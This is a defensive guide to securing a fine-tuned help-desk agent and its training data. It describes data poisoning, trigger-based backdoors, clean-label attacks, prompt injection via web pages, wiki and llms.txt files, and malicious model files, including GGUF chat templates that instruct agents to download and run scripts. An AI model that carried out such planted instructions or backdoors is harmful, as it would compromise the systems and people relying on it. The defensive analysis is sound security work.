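# Securing applications built on AI models, and protecting training data from manipulation

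## What an AI component is and where an attacker can reach it

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data and other people adapt to many uses. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most organisations that use such a model put it inside an application, where ordinary software gathers text, feeds it to the model and acts on the output. An AI component is the model together with this software.

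Securing an AI component draws on two fields. Conventional software security deals with problems such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. Adversarial machine learning studies attacks that work because a model learns its behaviour from data, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), has published a taxonomy of them. NIST points out that many AI systems are open to both kinds of attack. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such a proof for widely used learning algorithms. Most defences against attacks on models are therefore used because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

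A company that wants an assistant for its IT help desk might download an open model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller data set, in this case several years of support tickets. It might also connect the model to the company wiki and the web so the assistant can look things up. If the assistant can also reset passwords and run diagnostic commands on employees' computers, it is an agent, a model that acts through tools. NIST lists access to company documents and to a command line among the ways developers now extend language models.

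### From web pages to a running application

The assistant's model is first trained on web pages that strangers wrote. Most open pretraining corpora, the text collections for this first and largest training stage, start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its crawler collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains between 7 and 20 August 2026, and 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026). Anybody who runs one of those sites, or can post on one (in a comment thread, for example), can add text to the data for this stage.

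A developer then extracts the text from the pages' HTML code and filters it. Often a third party has already done part of this work. The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), for example, start from another group's pool of text extracted from Common Crawl's pages from before 2023. Further steps include using rules of thumb to discard bad pages, removing duplicates and balancing sources. Outsiders cannot change the data directly at this stage, but the people who maintain the pool and the filtering code can, and their choices make a large difference. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), a company's account of its own pipeline, reports 50 billion usable tokens (words or pieces of words) from a single crawl, where an older pipeline kept 40 billion.

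A planted page may get past one filter but not another, and a company that later downloads the model often can't tell whether the page was in the training data. Many developers publish the weights without the exact data mixture, the filtering pipeline or the rejected sources, as *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) observes.

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of the filtered corpus. The people with write access at this stage are the developer's engineers, the administrators of the storage and computing cluster, and the maintainers of open-source libraries that the training code calls. NIST treats control of source code as a separate attacker capability.

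Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent, using worked examples, preference data (judgements about which of two answers is better) and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents six stages from pretraining to reinforcement learning and comes with a saved copy of the weights from each. Post-training data sets are small compared with a web corpus. The set of worked examples in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) holds 871,000 samples and 7.23 billion tokens, about a seventh of what the FLUX pipeline kept from one crawl. Contractors who write or rate answers can add training data at this stage, and so can users if the developer trains on their conversations.

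Customers use a finished model through an API (a programming interface) or by downloading it. With an API, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the customer sends and receives text. The provider can replace the model at any time, and the customer can test it only through its inputs and outputs. Customers who download a model hold the weights themselves. For example, users can download the Swiss model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data sets, after accepting an acceptable-use policy. Its developers also publish all the training data for inspection. The publisher, the host, or a thief who takes over the publisher's account can alter a downloadable model. An attacker can also download the same model the company uses and practice attacks on it in private.

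When the company fine-tunes the model on past tickets, the people who wrote those tickets can also influence it. They include employees, as well as outsiders if the help desk accepts e-mail from customers or suppliers. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) noted that poisoning can reach any system whose owner retrains it on data from its own use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from conversations with the public and picked up offensive statements from them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, cites Tay as evidence that such attacks already happen in practice.

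Many people can write text that a running assistant reads. Every employee with an account can edit the wiki, and anyone can publish a web page. The output of a diagnostic command may also contain text that somebody else chose, such as a file name. Some site owners now publish files called llms.txt specifically for language models to read. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 crawl and found that a few contained hidden instructions for the model. Such a file can reach the assistant first through a training corpus and again, years later, when the assistant opens the site.

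### What the attacker can damage, and what limits the damage

Security engineers classify harm by which of three classical goals it violates. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can see it, so the assistant violates it by quoting one employee's ticket about medical leave to another. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owners intended. The assistant violates it by resetting a password for someone who does not own the account. Availability means that the system works when people need it, which is no longer true if the model answers every ticket with nonsense. NIST classifies attacks on models the same way, but uses "privacy" where other security taxonomies use "confidentiality". Its index lists instructions planted in outside material under all three headings, because the damage depends on what the attacker instructs the model to do.

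Two older ideas from software security help find the weak places in such a system and contain the harm. The first is the trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. When the assistant opens a web page, the page's text crosses a trust boundary as it enters the model's input. At an ordinary boundary, a programmer can check that a date field holds a date, but free text allows no such check because a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

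The other idea is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task needs. At the help desk, the account that runs diagnostic commands could be allowed to read the state of the disk and the network but not to install software. An attacker who took control of the assistant could then find out how much disk space a laptop has, but could not use that account to take over the laptop.

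### Four attacks

People use "poisoning" loosely for several attacks that differ in when they happen and what they change. The table separates four of them. In the last, which NIST calls evasion, a crafted input makes an unaltered model err.

| Attack | When it takes effect | What the attacker changes | At the help desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | In training | Training data and, through it, the weights | Tickets that teach the assistant a wrong procedure during fine-tuning |
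| Prompt injection | In use | Material that the model reads during a task, by adding instructions | A web page with a hidden instruction to run a command |
| Poisoning of a retrieval store | In use, after earlier planting | Documents that the assistant looks up | A wiki page with a false rule for checking a caller's identity |
| Evasion | In use | The attacker's own input | A malicious e-mail, forwarded for checking, whose wording makes the assistant rate it harmless |

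Only data poisoning alters the model's weights, which makes it harder to undo. If someone plants a false wiki page, the company can delete the page and remove it from the search index, and the assistant will stop repeating it. But if the model has been fine-tuned on a poisoned ticket, deleting the ticket doesn't change the model. The company has to discover the problem, then retrain from clean data or go back to an earlier copy of the model.

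The categories overlap in practice. A planted wiki page that contains a false fact only poisons the retrieval store, but one that contains a command also carries a prompt injection. An attack can also move from one row to another. If the assistant answers tickets for six months using a false rule from a wiki page, and the company then fine-tunes the next version on those tickets, the rule enters the training data even though the attacker never had access to that data.

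Evasion doesn't require planted documents or tampered training data, and it can be quite crude. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake login pages that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had crafted to mislead it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using any of the optimisation methods from the academic literature.

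### Poisoning that lowers quality and poisoning that plants a backdoor

Data poisoning is older than foundation models and began with spam filters. *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) tested a filter that estimated, for each word, how likely a message containing it was to be spam. The researchers added 100 random words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words to the body of each spam message, and two more to the subject line. After training on these messages, the filter treated everyday words as signs of spam. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, so more legitimate mail was marked as spam. The researchers saw no immediate danger, partly because all the most active spammers would have had to cooperate. John Graham-Cumming, who presented two attacks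 on another filter the same year, was not alarmed either. He recalled in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that one had failed and the other was impractical. (NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, but the 2004 experiment fits NIST's definition.) *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) went further by computing the poison. It attacked a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary, here two handwritten digits. The researchers took one image, gave it the wrong label, and altered it step by step in whichever direction most increased the classifier's errors. Adding this image to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they showed. They assumed an attacker who knows the training data, which they called generally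 unrealistic.

These attacks lower the quality of the whole model. NIST classifies them as availability attacks, because people switch off a filter that works badly enough. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a popular filter useless with 101 messages in a training set of about 10,000. That is 1% of the messages, but each one contained a dictionary's worth of words. They acknowledged that at 2% of the messages, the poison contained more than six times as many tokens as all the genuine mail. A poison rate, the share of training data that the attacker supplied, therefore means little without knowing whether it is measured in documents or tokens.

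This sort of poisoning is hard for an attacker to hide. According to NIST, routine measures of a model's accuracy usually reveal it. If the help-desk assistant gave bad answers to everyone, the company would find out within a day.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a visual pattern. In 2017, BadNets, the first published example, added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. According to NIST, the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and assigned any image with the patch to it. An accuracy test will not reveal such a backdoor if none of the test images has the patch. A backdoored help-desk assistant could handle thousands of tickets correctly but skip the identity check before a password reset whenever a certain phrase appeared.

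In targeted poisoning, a middle case without a trigger, the attacker wants the model to fail on a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants rival bids to go to a customer's spam folder. When they had good knowledge of the message they wanted to suppress, they kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time.

A backdoor attack ordinarily requires access to the training data and, later, to the model's input. Getting both is hard in many systems, but it is easier here because anyone who can open a ticket today may be writing part of next year's fine-tuning data, and can open another ticket once the new model is running. Such an attacker is still restricted, because the person who opens a ticket writes only the question, while the help-desk staff write the answer from which the model learns. Researchers call attacks under this restriction clean-label attacks, and NIST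 reports that they typically need more poisoned examples. The restriction does not apply to a member of staff who writes the answers, or to an outsider with that person's password.

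## Planning the defence: assets, attackers and who is responsible

A threat model is an account of what attackers could do to a particular system and what would stop them. Engineers write it during design, when it is still easy to change who has access to what. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires both the developer of an AI system and the organisation that runs it to analyse threats. It recommends that they cover attacks such as data poisoning in the analysis and review it regularly.

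### A threat model for the help desk

Planning starts with a list of assets, the things worth protecting. The international "Guidelines for secure AI system development" (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023) include models, data, user feedback, prompts, software, documentation, logs and assessments of a model's weaknesses. The help desk's assets include the model, the old tickets, the wiki and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model). The accounts through which the assistant resets passwords and runs commands are probably worth the most to an attacker. The logs are easy to overlook, but they contain what employees told the assistant, and the guidelines recommend treating them as sensitive data.

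The next step is to trace each piece of text from its writer to any action it can cause, marking the trust boundaries along the way. Most of the assistant's boundaries are at the model's input, where tickets, web pages, wiki pages and command output arrive. Another is where the model's output becomes a command or a password reset. This one is easier to guard because a reset request has a fixed form, such as an account name and a ticket number, that ordinary code can check.

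It helps to group attackers by what they can write to. A bored employee and a foreign intelligence service with an employee's stolen password can edit the same wiki pages, so the same control has to stop both. They differ in skill and patience, which matters when the company decides how much to spend on defence. ETSI allows operators to weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk.

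Finally, each path from an attacker to an asset needs a control. It helps to assume that the model does what the attacker wants, and then ask what would still prevent the harm. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a joint sheet by the US National Security Agency and six other agencies, similarly recommends that network defenders assume a breach "is inevitable or has already occurred". The table applies this approach to the help desk.

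| What the attacker writes | Who can write it | Harm if the model goes along | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket or e-mail | Any employee, customer or supplier | Reset of somebody else's password | Ordinary code checks the caller's identity before any reset |
| A web page | Anyone | A harmful command, or tickets sent to an outsider | A firewall allows only listed sites, and a person approves any command that changes something |
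| A wiki page | Any employee, or a thief with an employee's password | False advice, such as a wrong rule for checking identity | Only a few named people can edit pages about passwords and access |
| A file name or other text on a laptop | The laptop's user, or malware on it | A harmful command | The diagnostic account can read but not install or delete |
| An old ticket used for fine-tuning | Employees, customers and suppliers write questions; staff write answers | A wrong procedure or a backdoor in the weights | The company records who wrote each ticket and keeps a copy of the model from before fine-tuning |
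| The downloaded model file | The publisher, the host, or a thief with the publisher's account | A backdoor, or malicious code that runs when the file loads | The company compares the file's hash with the publisher's and first runs it on an isolated machine |
| A page in the pretraining corpus | Anyone who could publish on the web before the crawl | A backdoor in the weights | None at the source; only limits on the assistant's accounts |
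| The system prompt, settings or weights on the server | Administrators, or a thief with an administrator's password | Misuse of everything the assistant can reach | Administrators log in with a second factor, and a second person approves changes |
| The logs | Administrators, or a thief with an administrator's password | An attack that leaves no trace | The company keeps a copy in storage that nobody can alter |

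(A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches.)

The pretraining corpus is the one place where the company has no control over what an attacker writes, because it cannot remove a page from a collection that somebody else made years ago. It can still limit the damage by restricting the assistant's accounts. An account without permission to install software cannot install it, whether the command came from a web page, a wiki page or a backdoor. The company should therefore set these limits before it spends money on more specialised defences. The limits do not stop bad advice, though. If the assistant tells an employee to switch off the virus scanner and the employee does so, the attacker has succeeded without using the assistant's accounts.

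A threat model goes out of date when the system changes. ETSI requires it to be reviewed whenever somebody adds or updates a setting. If the company lets employees send the assistant screenshots, for example, images become another input that an outsider can create. ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk from functions a system doesn't need, such as a model's ability to handle several kinds of input when the system uses only one. The help desk could leave image input switched off until somebody needs it.

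### Who can check the data, the weights and the logs

The company may not be able to apply all of these controls itself, depending on whether it uses the model through a provider's API, downloads and hosts it, or also fine-tunes it.

| | Through a provider's API | Hosted by the company | Fine-tuned by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Only the provider can check it; the company can read whatever documentation the provider publishes | The publisher can check it, and so can the company if the publisher has released the data | The company can check its own tickets, but can check the earlier data only if the publisher has released it |
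| Weights | Only the provider can check them | The company can compare hashes and examine the weights | The company can examine the new weights, but has no publisher's hash to compare them with |
| Logs | The company can record what its application sends, receives and does; the provider controls records of the model's internal working | The company can record everything | The company can record everything, including the training run |

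A company that uses a model through an API has the least to defend, but it can also inspect the least. The international guidelines say that users of AI components often lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks, so suppliers should take responsibility for the security of customers further down the chain and tell them about any risks the suppliers cannot remove. ETSI likewise requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers cannot resolve.

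Such duties help only if the supplier accepts them, so a company that uses an API should put the important ones in its contract. It needs notice before the provider changes the model, and access to a fixed version while it tests the new one. ETSI recommends that developers offer versioned APIs and previews. The company should also find out whether the provider trains on its tickets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises providers to supply high-quality audit logs at no extra charge, and a customer can cite this advice in negotiations.

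A company that hosts the model takes on more of the work. The NSA and its partners wrote their sheet for organisations that run models developed by others, and expressly exclude those that only use systems somebody else has deployed. They tell the hosting organisation to demand a threat model from the developer, review the list of training data sources "when available", and inspect imported models in a separate environment before using them. They also stress preventing theft of the weights, for example by storing them in an isolated vault. That makes sense for a secret model, but anyone can download an unmodified open model, so the greater danger there is that somebody alters the company's copy. Theft matters again after fine-tuning, because an attacker with the weights may be able to reconstruct some of the tickets.

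Fine-tuning can also change the company's formal role. ETSI distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from system operators, who embed or run one, and data custodians, who control the permissions and integrity of data. One organisation can hold all three roles. A company that fine-tunes a model becomes a developer, with duties to document the data and test the result. A company that builds its own assistant around an API may already be a developer, since the definition includes creating a system. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which uses almost the same definitions, classes organisations that build an AI system for in-house use as likely developers and those that only use other people's components as likely operators.

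Some businesses probably fall outside these roles. The UK government says a vendor that sells models without developing or deploying them is unlikely to fall under the AI code, although other codes may apply. The same may be true of a site that only distributes models, even though it can alter the files it hosts.

### What the official documents ask for

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published the international guidelines in November 2023, and 19 international partners endorsed them. They cover design, development, deployment and operation in broad terms. For example, an organisation should apply "appropriate restrictions" to the actions an AI component can trigger, but must decide what is appropriate. The 2024 joint sheet expands only on deployment and operation, and is more concrete. It recommends firewalls with lists of permitted connections, multifactor login, encrypted storage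 and automatic alerts based on the logs.

The UK code followed on 31 January 2025, with 13 principles ranging from staff training to the disposal of old models. It is voluntary, but it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should") and names the role each principle mainly concerns. The government wrote it as a basis for an international standard. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and adopted the current European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, with nearly the same provisions. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted.

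The code and the standard warn that developers will probably discover poisoned web data only after training, "if at all". They therefore require developers to document how they obtained public training data, and recommend recording at least the address of each scraped page and the date of collection. If someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can check whether it was in the data. This documentation does not keep poisoned pages out of the data, however. The standard also does not specify how many records a developer should inspect or how often an attack may succeed in a test.

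In the United States, NIST is still working on its more detailed guidance, a set of control overlays that will adapt SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI system. The project has been called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST proposes five overlays. The closest matches to the help desk would be the one for adapting and using generative models and the one for single agents. So far the project page offers only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026.

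The Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, is also unfinished. Its preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to publish an initial public draft the same year. After three working sessions in April and May, the profile, which NIST now calls the *Cyber SI Profile*, still has the status "Reviewing Comments". A company that needs a checklist today would do better to start from the ETSI standard.

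### What EU law will require of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act is binding, but its Articles 10 and 15, which cover data governance and cybersecurity, apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A help-desk assistant would probably not qualify unless, for example, managers also used it to evaluate employees.

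Article 10 deals with data governance. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for collecting and preparing data, including attention to its origin, possible biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The article doesn't mention poisoning. Its rule on origin would help somebody trace a planted record, but its rule on errors might not catch one, because every answer in the poisoned tickets could be correct in a clean-label attack on the help desk.

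Article 15(5) does name poisoning. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack:

- manipulation of the training data (data poisoning)
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)
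- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws

The paragraph does not mention prompt injection, although a hidden instruction would arguably count as an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake. It also sets no test that a system must pass. The phrase "where appropriate" is sensible, since nobody can promise to detect every poisoned document, but it leaves developers unsure how much work is enough.

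The technical standards meant to settle such questions are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives their delay as one reason for amending the Act. The obligations for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in the products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ETSI standard may not fill the gap, since the catalogue entry for its Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation.

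### How far existing IT practice carries over

The NSA and its partners state that security practices for IT environments "apply to AI systems, too". This is right for everything around the model. Access control works because the operating system enforces it, whatever text the model produces. If the assistant's account has no permission to read the payroll database, no wording in a ticket can give it that permission. Segmentation, which means dividing a network so that a break-in stays in one part, also works whatever the model has learned. For example, a company can run the model on a machine that has no route to its payment systems.

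Logging is also still useful for AI applications, though a log may not show why the model acted as it did. It can show that the assistant reset a certain password at 3:14 after reading a certain wiki page, which may be enough to find the page and undo the reset. ETSI recommends analysing logs for signs of poisoning, but a backdoor used only once would leave a single odd record among thousands of ordinary ones.

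The guidance is weaker where it relies on testing. Programmers can fully specify a password-reset function (change the password only if the code matches, and otherwise refuse) and test it against that specification, but nobody can write a complete specification for answering whatever an employee might ask. Testers instead try a sample of questions and count the good answers, which provides little evidence about rare inputs. If a backdoor's trigger turned up by chance in one ticket in a million, a test on 10,000 tickets would have only about a 1% chance of including it, and a careful attacker would choose a phrase that never turns up by chance. A backdoored model could therefore meet the 2024 sheet's condition that results be "within acceptable limits" before a new model version goes live.

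Patching is the other practice that doesn't transfer well to AI models. A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software can usually correct a few lines and leave the rest alone, but a model's weights generally contain no such lines. The official documents partly reflect this. ETSI requires developers to provide security updates "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they cannot, and it recommends treating a major update as a new model that needs fresh security tests. The joint sheet has a heading about regular updates and patches, but the only advice under it is to evaluate a new model version fully before using it.

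Both documents also recommend being able to return to the last known good state. This works if the company still has a copy from before the attacker tampered with the system. But if the model was poisoned during pretraining, every copy the company has ever held is affected, and restoring an earlier one does not help. The recovery plan that ETSI requires should therefore include running the help desk without the assistant, with enough staff who know how to check a caller's identity and reset a password by hand.

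## Checking, hosting and updating the model

The help desk's team did not build its model and cannot read it line by line. The international guidelines from the Australian Cyber Security Centre tell organisations to treat other people's models and saved weights as untrusted code, because loading them could let an attacker run commands on the machine.

### Model files that can run code

A model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, but some file formats can also hold instructions that run when the model is loaded. Many developers save models with pickle, a Python module that can store almost any object a program has in memory. Pickle writes a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and the loading program carries them out. An instruction can call a Python function that starts another program or opens a network connection. An attacker's commands can therefore run before anyone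 has asked the model a question.

In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two such models on Hugging Face. Their code gave an outside computer control of the machine that loaded them, but the site's scanner had not marked either as unsafe. ReversingLabs attributed this to an unusual kind of compression and to a difference in how the scanner and Python process files. The scanner checked that a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions, and these files had a fault after the malicious code. Python executes instructions as it reads them, so it would have run that code before reaching the fault. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than a real campaign.

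A company can refuse pickle files and use weights-only formats such as safetensors, which avoid this problem because they contain no instructions and have no way to call a function. A safetensors file lists the name, size and number type of each table, followed by the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. An attacker might still exploit a bug in the loader.

A model usually arrives as a folder that holds settings as well as weights, and sometimes Python code for an unusual design. On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog found a fake model on Hugging Face whose settings pointed to code that stole passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the code ran if the user had switched on an option to trust remote code. The same day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved. JFrog found no real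 victims.

Leaving that option off did not always protect users of vLLM, a popular program for running language models on a server. Versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.14.0 could run code from a model's folder at startup whatever the user had chosen, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22807*. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes a second flaw, in which vLLM always allowed remote code to run for two families of models, even if the user had forbidden it. The team should therefore leave the option off and load every new model on an isolated machine first.

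A model can also do harm without running any code at load time. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports on a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five used GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer that, unlike pickle, has no instructions that run when the file is loaded. The attackers changed the chat template, a small script that arranges each conversation into the text given to the model.

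In two of the models, the template made every answer begin with a command that would unpack and start a Windows trojan. The trojan was stored at the end of the model file, which the loader does not read. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, points out that chatting with these models infected nobody, because the user still had to run the command. The other three contained instructions for agents with command-line access to download and run a script. The help-desk assistant is such an agent, so if it used one of these models, there might be no person to notice anything suspicious before the script ran. The researcher who did the scan has released a tool that checks GGUF files and their templates without running the model.

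### Hashes, signatures and what they prove

A hash can show that two copies of a file are identical, but not who made them. If the team gets the hash from the same page as the download, an attacker with access to the publisher's account can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature connects the file to an identity. The publisher signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

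CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition, describes the procedure for a model made up of many files:

1. The publisher computes a hash of each file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a single document, the manifest, and puts this into a standard form.
3. It signs the manifest with its private key.
4. The customer decides whose signatures to accept, and checks the one on the manifest with that publisher's public key.
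5. The customer computes the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. If one differs, the check fails.

A single signature for the whole folder prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights with, say, a genuine but outdated settings file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format that can cover weights, settings and data sets together. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. The customer should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

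All this depends on the private key staying secret. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid keeping a key for years. The publisher proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records every signature, so a publisher that watches the log can spot any it did not make.

A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the signer released, but not that the training data was clean. If a developer unknowingly trains on a poisoned web page, it will sign the resulting backdoor with the rest of the model, and every check will succeed. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance or robustness, which depend on the training process and the data. A publisher can also sign claims about a model, such as which data went into it or how it scored on a test. The customer then knows who made the claim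 and can stop trusting that publisher if it turns out to be false, but cannot tell from the signature whether the claim is true.

The signer may not have meant to release the file. On 21 October 2026, the release system of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to many models, "built, signed and published" a malicious version of the library.

### What an inventory records

When somebody reports a bad model or library, the team needs to find out quickly whether it uses it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends documenting the sources of training data, a model's limits and likely failures, and hashes or signatures. It mentions model cards, data cards and software bills of materials (lists of all the components in a program) as useful forms for this. The help desk's inventory could look like this:

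| Component | What the team records | How it helps in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Publisher, version, download date, and a hash of every file, including the chat template | Shows whether a reported file is in use, and since when |
| Training data | The sources the publisher names; a fixed copy of the tickets used for fine-tuning | Lets the team trace a poisoned ticket and retrain without it |
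| Libraries and serving software | Exact versions and hashes, including libraries that other libraries install | Shows whether a security notice applies |
| System prompt and settings | The full text of each version, and who approved it | Lets the team restore the same behaviour |
| Accounts and keys | Where each key is stored, what it opens and who can cancel it | Tells the team what to revoke |

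People may enter wrong information in an inventory. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that two inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's origins without cryptographic proof. Model signatures do not cover where the training data came from.

### Isolating the inference server

The inference server is the machine that holds the model and computes its answers. The NSA and its partners recommend running models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, which separate the models from the rest of the computer. The help desk's server needs to accept connections only from the application and doesn't need to open any itself. Web searches and password resets can run on another machine, which keeps their keys off the server.

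The agencies also advise storing encryption keys in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys, separate from the encrypted model. A thief who copies the disk then cannot read the model. But encryption does not protect against an attacker who controls the running server, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them.

An attacker could gain such control through a fault in the serving software. A serious fault in vLLM, disclosed on 2 February 2026, consisted of two errors. When a user sent an invalid image, vLLM returned an error message containing a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where it is, and NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* estimates that this leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. The other error, in the JPEG 2000 image decoder of the video software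 vLLM relied on, allowed an attacker to overwrite memory. Together, the two errors could let an attacker run commands on the server.

Orca Security reported that an attacker needed only to submit a video link, without logging in, and that the flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Nobody had publicly confirmed an attack at that point. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1 fixed it. vLLM has more than 3 million downloads a month, according to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists three of its own AI products as affected. Far fewer servers were probably exposed, because many downloads are repeats and the video link attack works only on servers that accept video.

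A help desk that had left image and video input switched off would have been at little risk. An attacker who got in anyway could read the tickets passing through the server and alter the answers. But the server would hold no account for resetting passwords, and the firewall would stop the attacker from sending the weights to their own computer.

### A malicious release of an AI library

LiteLLM is an attractive target because it stores keys to the model providers its users pay for. Its later analysis traced the October attack to an exposed key rather than the recently patched flaw suspected in early reports. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* recounts that a file with the master key to one of the project's internal systems ended up in a public code repository on 27 May. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled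 this one. On 10 October, an attacker used it to obtain a login token (a stored credential that works like a password) with owner's rights over all the project's code, and then similar tokens from two engineers.

After an earlier attack in March, LiteLLM allowed only an account tied to one laptop in the office to publish releases, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. In the week of the later attack, the team relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could publish fixes together. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another, so requiring a second person's approval did not prevent the attack.

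The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, for less than two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. It searched for passwords and keys every time Python started, even if the application never used LiteLLM. About four and a half hours after the first data left victims' systems, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud logins could reach, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

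Companies that had pinned an older version, by naming the exact one to install, did not receive the malicious one. Those whose container settings asked for "latest" or "main-stable" could get it, because a publisher can move such labels to a new file. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned at the time of the March attack, when users downloaded malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI says those versions were available for 2 hours 32 minutes, whereas LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. LiteLLM had made the same mistake with Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had taken over. Its build system always installed the newest version, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains.

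PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every package. It also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore packages newer than a certain age, such as three days. This would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks, as well as the two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework that attackers published on 17 November 2026. PyPI removed the first version after 31 minutes and the second after about eight, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. A cooldown doesn't stop malware that stays hidden for longer than the waiting period. It would also delay a fix like vLLM 0.14.1, so someone on the team has to read security notices and let urgent fixes through.

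### Testing a new model version before using it

The help desk should pin its model in the same way, by hash if it downloads the model and by exact version name if it uses an API. The pin has to cover the whole folder. The two GGUF models with the hidden trojan already contained it before 26 November, but they did not produce the command to start it until their template was updated that day. Someone who had kept the earlier copy would still have had the trojan on disk, but the model would not have produced that command.

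Before an update, the team runs the old and new versions on the same tests. These should include ordinary tickets with known good answers, requests the assistant must refuse, and hidden instructions from past attacks. The tests should also check that the output is still in the format the application expects, since a new model can word a reset request differently and break the code that reads it. The new version can then answer real tickets for a week, with only the testers seeing its answers.

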